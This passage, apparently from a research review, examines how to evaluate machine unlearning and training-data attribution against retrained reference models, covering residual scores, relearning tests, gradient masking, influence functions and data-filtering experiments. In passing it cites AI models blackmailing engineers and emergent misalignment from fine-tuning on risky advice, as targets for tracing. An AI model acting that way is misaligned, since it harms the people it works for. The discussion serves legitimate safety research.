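Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A margin of 0 means p is 0.5, and a margin of 1 means it is about 0.73. Each example has one set of margins from the unlearned models and another from the retrained models. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and averaging it over examples gives an overall score.

If both collections are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by d, the divergence is d² / (2σ²). A difference of 1 contributes 0.5 when σ is 1, but 8 when σ is 0.25. The same gap therefore counts for much more on examples where retrained models agree with each other than on those where they disagree. Comparing the two collections is closer to Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning than any comparison with one model can be.

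This approach takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues considered a similar one from a 2023 unlearning competition, whose guidelines involved more than 500 copies of the model, and rejected it as infeasible for language models. A cruder version is feasible with small proxy models. A researcher who has already trained five references to measure retraining noise can check, example by example, whether the unlearned models fall within the references' range. Five models are too few to describe a whole distribution, but they can show that a gap is much too large to be noise.

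### The normalised residual

Raw scores are hard to compare between tests. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, put them on a common scale:

R = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

R is 0 when the unlearned model matches the reference and 1 when unlearning has changed nothing. Suppose the average probability of a correct answer is 0.8 in the original model, 0.1 in the reference and 0.3 after unlearning. Then R = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.29, so 29% of the effect of the data remains. The formula also works for behaviour. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment rates of 45% in the original model and 31% in the reference, so an unlearned model at 38% would have an R of 0.5.

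A negative residual means the model has overshot the reference. Averaging residuals can hide this, because overshooting on some questions cancels leftover knowledge on others. Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, unlearned them in that language, then asked about them in many others. With a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, the average residual in the other languages was about −0.1, which looks like complete removal, but the residual in the worst language was 0.26. With RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, removal was complete in the original language, but the average residual was 0.37 in the others and 0.75 in the worst.

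The ratio also becomes unstable when the data had little effect. In the example above, changing the reference from 0.10 to 0.07 or 0.13 keeps R between about 0.25 and 0.32. If the original instead scores 0.20 and the unlearned model 0.13, R is 0.30 with a reference of 0.10, but 0.46 with a reference of 0.07 and 0 with a reference of 0.13. It is better to report the three raw scores beside the residual, and to omit the residual if the original and reference models differ by little more than retraining noise.

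### Running the reference through the test

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, checked these scoring methods on nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters and five seeds per model. They continued the pretraining of each model on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to be forgotten and four to be retained. Without the retained facts, restoring the weights from before this training would have been a perfect solution.

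Their reference model went through the same stream of training with the four forget facts left out. It started from the same pretrained weights, so it too was not retrained from scratch, but it is better matched than a reference that skips part of the training. They then produced 820 unlearned models using various methods.

A common way to score such models is to compare their predictions with the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung asked the models that scored well about the same facts in new words. On average, the loss on the correct answers was 2.82 nats lower (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16) than it would have been if the models had never learned the facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. The models had learned to match the reference on particular sentences but still knew the facts.

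The methods that train on a forgetting objective, such as gradient ascent, mostly suppressed the phrasings used in training, while those that edit the weights more directly caused forgetting across phrasings but also damaged facts the model was supposed to keep. A test would need to include both new phrasings and retained facts to detect both failures.

Yang and Yeung's most useful step was testing the retrained reference model itself. Their initial tests used fixed thresholds. A model had to show no significant leftover knowledge, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and pass a "round trip", in which they taught it the forgotten facts again and checked that its predictions on other text came back to within 0.5 nats of the original model's. The reference passed the first test in 43 of the 45 cases, but passed all three in only one. The thresholds were badly set, since the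 reference is the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

The thresholds were too strict for the task. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed. But even the original model, which had been taught the retained facts and never unlearned anything, met the 0.5-nat limit on those facts in only 4 cases, because models this small had not memorised them well enough. Without checking the original model, the low pass rate would have looked like strong evidence against every method.

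They also rebuilt the reference three times for one model in each family to see how much it varied. The 90th percentile of the per-fact gaps between rebuilt references had a median of 0.93 nats across families and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and the reference can't show that unlearning failed, since two retrained models can differ by as much.

Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds relative to the reference, with this noise as the tolerance. Now 38 of the 820 models passed, but 29 of them came from the Qwen family, where the tolerance was 2.92 nats. That is more than the 2.82 nats of leftover knowledge that had discredited the usual scoring method. With the smallest tolerance applied to every family, only four models passed. When the tolerance is based on noise, a noisier reference makes the test easier to pass, so the reference's noise needs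 a limit. Averaging several references would be better still, because it reduces the noise itself.

The tolerances are rough because they come from only four forget facts per model and three rebuilt references per family. The problem with the fixed thresholds is much more certain because it appeared in almost every case.

Some researchers would like to avoid training a reference by using facts the model was never taught as a stand-in for forgotten ones. This worked reasonably well for Yang and Yeung's invented facts but failed on TOFU. The TOFU reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, while the loss on questions the model had never seen was about 8. The reference could partly guess the forgotten answers because it had learned about TOFU's other authors. Forgotten stories about AI would probably be similar to TOFU, because a model can infer a good deal about fictional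 robots from everything else it has read.

### What the questions and activations can hide

Guessable answers also affected the results of *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), which tested six unlearning methods at three learning rates on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The reference model answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly without having been trained on them. Accuracy much below 77% therefore meant that a method had lowered accuracy too far, although many studies treat lower accuracy on forgotten questions as better.

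Of the 234 unlearned models, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Khan and colleagues checked whether each of these was closer to the reference than the original model was. Unlearning had moved 132 of them closer in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but it had moved 159 farther away as measured by the distance between internal activations in a late layer.

This is good evidence that similar scores don't imply similar models. It is weaker evidence that the methods failed, because Khan and colleagues trained only one reference for each model and dataset. A second reference with a different seed might also have been far from the first in activation space. The reference and the original shared a seed, which may have made them unusually alike. Weight distance was a poor measure of learning in Speck and Shepard's experiment, and activation distance may have the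 same problem. Researchers should measure activation distance between two retrained models before treating it as a sign of leftover knowledge.

A behavioural test in the same study is easier to interpret. Khan and colleagues trained new models on several orders of the answer options, so that they learned the content of each answer rather than just its position. Of the forgotten science questions that a model got wrong in the usual order, the unlearned models got 25% right in all the other orders, against 6% for the reference. Guessing can't easily explain the difference, since both figures come from the same test. On a second dataset the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect is not universal.

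Tests designed to uncover hidden knowledge can also add knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the TOFU authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. Some regularity in how the questions were written must help a model guess. If an unlearned model's score on forgotten authors rises after fine-tuning on retained ones, this does not show that the model remembered anything.

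They raise a similar concern about adversarial prompts, which are strings of tokens that a search program finds to make an unlearned model answer correctly. In principle, the prompt itself could contain the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions take about 1,430 bits.

But capacity is only an upper limit. The prompts had been optimised on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how they could contain hundreds of answers. In Feng and colleagues' own experiment, a prompt optimised on seven questions raised an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model from 39.9% to 53.8% on the biology test WMDP-Bio. They interpret this as the prompt adding knowledge, but the prompt might instead have made the model better at using what it already knew, or at picking a letter in a multiple-choice test.

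Their results on answer formats somewhat support the second reading. An adversarial prompt gave 53.9% accuracy on an unlearned model when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out an answer. The second number is more relevant to misuse.

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test can add, and testing in the formats people will use. A reference model allows a more direct check, because researchers can apply the same prompt or fine-tuning to it and to the unlearned model. If both improve equally, the test supplied the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves much more, it probably still had some of it.

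### Relearning tests

Comparison with a retrained model is most valuable in relearning tests, in which a researcher fine-tunes a model on the forget set, or on similar text, and measures how quickly the removed ability returns. A model in which the ability was only suppressed should regain it sooner than the retrained model, which has to learn it for the first time.

Asking a model questions may not show whether its knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from its logits, the scores it converts to probabilities, for the forgotten answers. This divides the odds of each answer by about 22,000 but leaves the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that relied only on its predictions. Yang and Yeung point out that relearning would immediately show that the knowledge was still there.

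Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to chance. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on just five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples are too few to teach that much biology, so RMU must have left most of the model's knowledge intact.

The loss measured before relearning can be a very poor guide to how long forgetting will last. *DETER* compared two ways of suppressing medical knowledge during the pretraining of a 113-million-parameter model. In one, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which are used to set the size of each update. In the other, they kept separate averages. The loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 nats with shared averages and by only 0.47 with separate ones. Yet both models took about 1.6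 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model to reach the medical loss of an unfiltered one. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

Researchers usually measure relearning by the number of tokens a model needs to reach the original model's loss. This count depends on the learning rate, the text and the threshold, so a count from one study means little in another. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model, because a slow recovery may only reflect a bad learning rate. Reporting the whole loss curve also helps, because two models can reach the threshold after the same number of tokens even though one recovered most of the ability much earlier.

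### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used relearning to compare filtering with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge during pretraining and deletes that part at the end. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology.

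Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and hidden units, which process it. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology. Training then depended on how an article was labelled:

- Biology articles could update only the reserved weights. The program calculated all the gradients as usual and set the others to zero.
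- For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switched off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant for data with imperfect labels. An article about a naturalist may contain a lot of biology but not be labelled as such, so a filter would leave it in. With masking, the reserved weights already handle biology by the time the model trains on such an article, so they should receive most of the update. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller experiment, where unlabelled text of the unwanted kind produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than other text did.

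The masked model was compared with two filtered ones. A narrow filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A broad filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the reported losses are averages over three runs. The masked model knew less biology than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the broadly filtered one. Its loss on other subjects was slightly higher, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training computation.

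They then fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until each reached the biology loss of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU mostly hid the knowledge, but the effect of masking lasted as long as that of leaving the labelled articles out of training. Similarly, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood far more fine-tuning than models protected after pretraining.

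The masked model may have relearned slowly only because it was a slightly worse model. To check, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general text matched the masked model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model's recovery matched that of the model with the narrow filter. This suggests that masking is about as durable as filtering.

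Both filtered models were trained on some biology in other articles, so neither can serve as a reference for a model that knows no biology. For that comparison, Shilov and colleagues needed a corpus where they knew exactly what to remove, so they used simple children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, masking came close to a model trained on no Spanish, while a filter that missed the same 1% did much worse.

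This corpus also let them express leftover knowledge as an amount of training data. They trained ordinary models on all the English text and a known number of Spanish tokens, from very few to many, and plotted the Spanish loss of each. For a masked model, they could then read off how many Spanish tokens would have produced the same loss. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had gone unlabelled, and the masked model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

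965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067

So the rest of the model had learned about as much from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.7% of that text. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

Measuring what unlearning left behind in equivalent training tokens is more meaningful than using a percentage of accuracy. A developer who knows that unlearning left the equivalent of a million tokens can compare that with what a filter would have missed. The same could be done for alignment by training a series of small models on known amounts of text about treacherous AI. This would take many runs, with several seeds at each amount if the outcome is noisy, such as the rate of misaligned choices.

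Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues see this as encouraging for larger models, but all of these models are tiny, and English and Spanish are much easier to separate than biology and medicine. The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting weights can make a model give certain words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments by training a small adjustment to the output, but not when measuring leakage.

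### Is a filtered model the best possible result?

*DETER* produces a model that is harder to retrain on medicine than one that is only filtered. It filters out medical documents, but after every 50 steps of normal training, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of them to raise the model's loss on them. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the loss of an unfiltered model.

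| Parameters | Filter alone | Filter, then RMU | Filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20, to two million tokens. That is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining, and anyone who can fine-tune the model at all can do that much. Loss on general text was almost unchanged, although the model got noticeably worse at biology. Each setting had only one pretraining run, and the largest model used a gentler form of suppression than the others, so how exactly the increase grows with size is uncertain.

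Whether this result beats the reference or fails to match it depends on why the researcher wanted the reference. Someone releasing a model's weights wants dangerous knowledge to be as hard to restore as possible. For that purpose, filtering is one of several options, and *DETER* shows that it can be outperformed.

Someone who wants to know how the medical documents affected the model needs an accurate copy of the model trained without them, so overshooting that model's loss is an error. At 1,030 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 4.09 nats, compared with 1.27 for filtering. With the filtered model as the reference, the residual is (4.09 − 1.27) / (0 − 1.27), or about −2.2, which puts the suppressed model farther from the reference than the unfiltered model is. RMU overshot even more, with a residual of −2.7, yet was almost as easy to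 retrain as the filtered model, so the residual and the relearning test measure different things.

The filtered model may be an imperfect reference, since its corpus still contained some medical text. Suppression could then have brought the model closer to one with no medical knowledge. Filtering individual tokens, which also removes medical passages from otherwise harmless documents, raised the medical loss by 3.04 nats. But the resulting model needed only 0.23 million tokens to recover, about a ninth as many as the suppressed model. Having less medical knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the suppressed model's higher loss, but little of its resistance to relearning.

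The same difference would matter in an experiment on science fiction. A developer could train a model against every story in which an AI turns on its makers, and the model might then blackmail engineers less often than one that had never been trained on those stories. That could be a good safety measure. But using it in place of a model retrained without the stories would exaggerate how much they had contributed to the blackmail, and filtering them out would then reduce blackmail less than the developer expected.

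## Scoring data attribution against retraining

Researchers also use retrained models to check data attribution methods, which usually score each training example. A developer could use the scores to find the stories most likely to have encouraged blackmail, then retrain a small model without them to check. How accurate the scores look depends heavily on which retraining experiment the developer runs.

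### How influence functions work

To estimate what leave-one-out retraining would do for one example z out of N, researchers work out how the best weights would shift if z's share of the training loss were slightly smaller, then extend that shift in a straight line to full removal. The result is

weights without z ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ g_z

Here θ is the trained weights, g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Removing z moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss on z. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes that movement larger in directions where the training loss is flat and smaller in directions where it curves sharply.

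Suppose the whole model is one number, fitted to the examples 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 by minimising half the mean squared error. The fitted value is their mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so the estimated value without that example is 5 − 5/5 = 4. The true value is 3.75, the mean of the other four. The linear estimate therefore misses 20% of the effect, but with a thousand examples it would miss only 0.1%.

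To predict the change in loss on a test example, researchers multiply the shift in weights by the gradient of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A positive result means z had been reducing the test loss. To study behaviour instead, researchers can replace the test loss with a measure such as the log probability of a blackmail threat.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate it. For language models, they usually use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a full curvature matrix of 280 trillion entries, while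 the two small matrices have 34 million between them. EK-FAC then re-estimates the strength of the curvature in each main direction from data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to a model with 52 billion parameters.

### What the estimates track in neural networks

The formula assumes that training finds the single best set of weights. Neural networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* measured how this affects the formula's predictions for networks that classify handwritten digits. The researchers retrained each network 20 times, leaving out a different training example each time, and correlated the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones.

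| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the correlations with retraining are rough. The rank correlation for the two-layer network was 0.01, so a few extreme values probably produced the −0.55. The correlations with the proximal Bregman response, in the last column, are much more consistent. To compute this response, researchers start from the finished weights and make the model worse on the deleted example, while penalising changes to its other predictions and large changes to its weights. This is close to what a careful unlearning method does, so influence functions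 predicted mild unlearning much better than retraining.

The paper argues that this quantity is still useful, and in one respect better than retraining. If the original run stopped early, continuing it without one example mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of extra training. The proximal Bregman response leaves out the effect of extra training. Influence functions are therefore a reasonable way to choose which documents to read first, but not to answer the science-fiction question.

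Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain the poor match with retraining differently: removing one example from thousands barely changes the expected outcome, so retraining noise can hide the effect even when the estimate is right. When they compared estimates with the distribution of outcomes over many retrained models, common attribution methods did well. They also proved that influence functions don't need a single best solution. If training lasts long enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the exact sensitivity of the final weights to an example converges to the influence formula, apart from movement in directions where the training loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the exact sensitivity and the formula reached about 90% late in training.

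Both explanations could be correct, and averaging over seeds would help separate them. If agreement with retraining keeps improving as researchers add seeds, noise was the main problem. If it levels off well below 1, the estimates are measuring something other than the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments used small networks, and their theorem describes training that settles into a minimum. Developers usually stop training language models well before they reach one, so it's unclear how far these reassuring results apply to language models.

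### Attribution for one particular run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid retraining noise by fixing the seed and predicting how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method saves information about the training run, then works backwards from the final model through every update, adding up how each example's weight in the loss affected the outcome. The result is a metagradient, meaning a gradient through the entire training process. A single metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

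Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the instruction data. Their method, MAGIC, predicted test losses that had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while EK-FAC and another leading method did no better than chance. For an image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, since the other methods estimate an average over random seeds. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change.

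MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each outcome explained. A researcher with a hundred blackmail scenarios could average them into one measure and run MAGIC only once, but that would still take far too much compute for a commercial model. MAGIC also works only when the outcome responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand are enough to ensure this. The method then does not account for what the model learned in those steps, which may matter, depending on the question.

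### The linear datamodeling score

The correlations that Ilyas and Engstrom report are linear datamodeling scores. *TRAK* (2023) introduced this score for comparing attribution methods, and it has become the standard. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average outcome.
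3. Predict each outcome by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes.

Researchers usually repeat the last two steps for many test questions and average the results.

In a hypothetical example, a corpus has six groups of documents, A to F. An attribution method estimates that they contribute 6, 4, 3, 1, 0 and −2 points, respectively, to the rate of misaligned answers. Five models are each trained on three of the groups.

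| Groups kept | Predicted contribution | Actual misalignment | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 13 | 41% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 9 | 36% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A, D, F | 5 | 38% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C, D, E | 4 | 30% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B, D, F | 3 | 33% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8

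A random ranking of five subsets would score at least 0.8 one time in fifteen. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that rank correlations from few subsets are also biased, and uses a classical correction. Here the correction would raise the estimate from 0.8 to 1.0, which mostly shows how little can be learned from five subsets. In an image-classification experiment, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96.

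Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. A method that overestimates every difference tenfold gets the same score as one that predicts them exactly. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, EK-FAC's predictions were not even of the right order of magnitude. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether some text added two points or twenty to the misalignment rate needs to check the predicted sizes as well.

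### Why noise caps the score

Retraining noise lowers the score of even a perfect method, because the ranking it has to match is partly random. For ordinary correlation, Vary and colleagues give the reduction as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset. λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. Rank correlation behaves almost the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated λ in three experiments, each with random halves of the data, and their estimates imply these limits for a perfect method:

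| Experiment | λ | Limit with 1 seed | Limit with 5 seeds | Limit with 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, fine-tuned to match questions with answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The image classifier started from new random weights in every run, while each of the other two always started from the same pretrained model, which probably explains some of the difference in noise. A score of 0.45 could therefore be nearly perfect in one experiment and mediocre in another.

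In the GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC scored 0.464 with five seeds per subset. Dividing by the limit of 0.96 raises the score only to about 0.48, so noise explains very little of the shortfall. Vary and colleagues' correction estimates and subtracts the noise using as few as two seeds per subset. It reproduced the usual five-seed scores with two to five times fewer training runs.

Noise matters much more when researchers remove less data. If the effects of examples are additive, leaving out a random 1% produces about 1/25 as much variance in the outcome as leaving out half. For GPT-2, λ would rise from 0.39 to about 10, and a perfect method tested with one seed per subset could score only 0.30. The maximum score would be even lower if only a single example were left out.

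A high score on random subsets doesn't guarantee that removing the highest-ranked examples will change a model's behaviour. Random halves of the training data contain some of every kind of text, whereas a developer wants to remove one kind completely. The remaining documents may also teach the same behaviour.

### Filtering the data behind seven behaviours

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post from July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested this kind of removal on OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public training data. They fine-tuned the midtrained model on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data with the same mix of categories. To save compute, they froze the original weights and trained a rank-64 adapter, which adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices with a shared dimension of 64.

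They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They then ranked all the documents by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour. They produced one ranking with EK-FAC and another with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and separates text that shows the behaviour from text that does the opposite. They used a related method to find documents on which fine-tuning had shifted the activations in the same direction as on questions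 that bring out the behaviour. They also had a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rate every document.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents, and in a second round the top 25%, then trained a new adapter from the same midtrained model. For comparison, they removed the same number of documents at random. Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly fell more with targeted removal than with random removal. Removing the documents chosen by a probe also seemed to reduce the citing of ethical frameworks, but the model from that run had hardly learned to act as an assistant and scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviours. In a separate experiment on presenting both sides, they progressively removed the documents chosen by the judge, which never reduced the behaviour more than random removal did.

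Removing the 2,500 documents that a method ranked highest did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. This is especially surprising because only about 50 documents (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". It would be worth deleting those 50 or so documents directly to check whether the rankings had missed some of them.

The evidence on refusal is stronger because it comes from both removing and adding data. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, did not increase refusal. Refusal came back when Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the quarter of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal.

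### A control with known bad data

The methods might have been bad at finding relevant documents. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on such narrow bad advice can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each method removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

| Method | Risky documents left | Misaligned answers |
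|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC beat random removal by 1.8 points, which sampling error alone could explain, since each rate comes from 800 answers and the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Seed noise could add to that error, and may also help explain why the activation method gave a lower misalignment rate than EK-FAC while leaving more risky documents in place.

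This control shows that at least two of the methods can find data responsible for a behaviour, but the task was much easier than tracing a natural behaviour because half the documents were bad, the bad ones all came from one source, and a model trained only on the harmless half was not misaligned. The methods could also remove half the data instead of a tenth or a quarter. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a family of benchmarks that test whether attribution ranks known supporting examples first, and success on those may also be hard to carry over to natural behaviours. A better control for alignment work would plant a small amount of data that causes the behaviour, written in several styles, and mix it with ordinary text that weakly encourages the same behaviour.

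### Why filtering failed

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Nearly every document might push the model slightly towards these behaviours, so no small group of documents causes them. Or the model might have learned in midtraining how assistants behave, and fine-tuning on almost any set of answers then makes it behave that way.

Several results support the second explanation. OLMo-3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, including an instruction dataset that the developers partly reused for fine-tuning. Coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, although feelings and bold type increased less. Starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," moved it towards the fine-tuned model on most of these behaviours but did not affect refusal.

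Midtraining can't easily explain all of filtering's weak results. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned an OLMo-3 checkpoint from before midtraining, for four times as long, and repeated the data removals for two behaviors, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings at 10%, but still less well than they had expected. Either the influence was spread over much of the fine-tuning data or pretraining had already taught the model something about assistants, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

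The behaviour measurements add some doubt, because part of what looks like a change in political leaning or formatting may be a change in how often the model answers the question at all. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant-style answer 14.5% of the time, the study's fine-tuned model 49%, and the developers' finished model 98%. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often also gave fewer usable answers.

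Bold type seemed the simplest test, since a program can remove it without attribution. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This finding is unsettled, because a reader who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that removing bold helped when applied to the right documents. In that replication, the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions differed.

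*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The study used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and measured whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight did not reliably have a larger effect than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had a much larger and more lasting effect.

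They then tested refusal on OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests, the original model scored 0.84. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal gave 0.83, and deleting random ones gave 0.81. Rewriting the supportive examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.42, against 0.63 for rewriting random ones. The deletion result seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee, who succeeded with deletion, but they removed at least four times as large a share of the data and got their best results from judges and probes. Rewriting is also a form of the substitute design. It shows that changing the selected examples is an effective way to teach a new behaviour, but that is weaker evidence that their original text taught the old one.

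One commenter called the title of Rosser and Lee's post mildly misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. The objection is fair, since O'Brien and colleagues' filters had large effects on what their models knew. Rosser and Lee started every retraining run from weights already shaped by earlier training stages, so their main experiment estimates what the fine-tuning data added to one midtrained model. If midtraining also included documents that validate people's feelings, removing such documents only from fine-tuning is like using a filter that misses most of its target.

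To find the source of such a behaviour, a researcher would have to remove the relevant documents from every training stage that contains them. Repeating OLMo-3 7B's midtraining would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 3,700 H100-hours at the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs. A 1-billion-parameter model could train on the same 100 billion tokens in about 530 hours. Six of these smaller runs, three with the documents and three without, would take less compute than one run of the 7B model.

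## Comparing training objectives and later training stages

A behaviour can also come from what training rewards, as Anthropic suspected was the case with Claude Opus 4's blackmail. To test this, a researcher trains one model with the suspected objective and one without it. The second model still needs an objective, so the researcher has to choose a replacement, whereas training text can be left out without replacing it.

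### What the two runs can share

Ideally, the two models would have the same training data, use the same compute and end up equally capable. That almost never happens, because for a given model and objective, the length of training determines all three.

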